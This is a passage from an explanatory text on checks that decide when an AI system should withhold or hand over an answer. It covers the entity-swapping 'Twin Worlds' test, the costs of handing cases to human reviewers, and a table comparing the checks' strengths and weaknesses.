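*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer depends on its evidence by changing the evidence. It replaces the people, places, organisations and dates in a question and its documents with invented ones, while keeping the relations between them. The model answers the new version, and a program translates any invented names in the answer back into the originals. If the model took its first answer from the documents, the translated answer should match it. If the model answered from memory, its memory will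 be little help with the invented names. The program repeats this test until it has three translated answers, and releases the original answer only if at least two of them match it.

In one example, the model was asked which position Gareth Bale played in his final season, given a document that says only that he spent much of his career as a winger. It answered "winger" in all five ordinary samples, so an agreement check would have released the answer. When the researchers replaced his name, the model responded to two of the three versions that it had no information, and the program abstained.

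The results for GPT-5.1 compare Twin Worlds with a program that scores whether the documents contain enough information:

| Method | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Score for sufficient evidence | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% |

Twin Worlds abstained on nearly as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency score did, and almost never abstained on questions the model could answer. On 200 harder unanswerable questions, it abstained 71% of the time, compared with 9% for agreement among samples and 11% for the sufficiency score. This comparison is biased in favour of Twin Worlds, because Nguyen and colleagues chose questions on which both of the other methods favoured answering. But four other methods that were not used to select the questions also abstained on only 18 to 31%.

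The method suits questions about named things and doesn't extend to mathematics. It also can't detect false evidence. If a web page gives a namesake's birthday, the page still supports the same wrong date after the person is renamed throughout, so the answer passes.

### Handing the case over

A system that withholds an answer can pass the case to another program or to a person. The online shopping assistant described earlier is a deployed example of the first kind with measured results, in which specialised models report problems to a coordinator. Xie and colleagues first used a program to check that each response was a valid query or a properly formatted abstention, then used a language model to judge whether it met the request. The judge agreed with human experts on 88.3% of 1,050 samples, so its error rate of 11.7% is slightly larger than the reported gain of 10.4 percentage points. This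 makes the size of the gain uncertain. If the judge erred equally often on both versions of the assistant, its errors would have made the gain look smaller than it was.

Xie and colleagues also measured the cost of adding judges when they used language models to label training examples. The best single judge was right on 90.5% of the labels it assigned (its precision). Accepting a label only when four judges agreed raised precision to 96.2%, at about 20 times the cost.

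Whether to involve a person depends on how often that person would be right on the cases in question. Under the earlier scoring rule, in which a wrong answer loses L points, suppose that asking a person costs *c*. If the person is right with probability *h*, handing over beats abstaining when

*h* > (L + *c*)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and *c* = 0.2, the person must be right more than 80% of the time on the cases the system hands over, which are often harder than average. The workload can also be heavy. If people took every question that Llama 3.1 8B declined under the 10% target, they would receive 392 out of every 1,000.

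A human reviewer also needs information that the system lacked or ignored. The Dutch officials saw only the algorithm's label, so they had almost no basis for correcting it. A radiologist who receives a disputed scan should see the image, the classifier's label and the conflicting laboratory result.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
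| Conformal threshold | Errors with low confidence | Confident errors, changed conditions and mistakes in the labels | Labelled examples and withheld right answers |
| Claim deletion | Poorly supported claims in long answers | Omissions and false claims with high scores | Scoring every claim, and sometimes empty answers |
| Designed defeaters | Failures that designers foresaw | Failures that nobody foresaw | Independent data and users' time |
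| Epistemic classifier | Unfamiliar or borderline inputs | Errors that the nearby training labels share | Storing and searching the training data |
| Twin Worlds | Answers that don't depend on the evidence | False evidence and evidence about someone else | Three more runs for each question |
| Handing over | Errors that the other system or person can recognise | Errors that both would make | Delay and labour |

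Developers can combine these checks, but their order affects any statistical guarantee. If a hospital removes corrupt scans before applying the threshold to the classifier's labels, the remaining scans are a different mix from the original set. Engineers should therefore set the threshold on held-out scans that have passed the same check, and reset it whenever the check changes.
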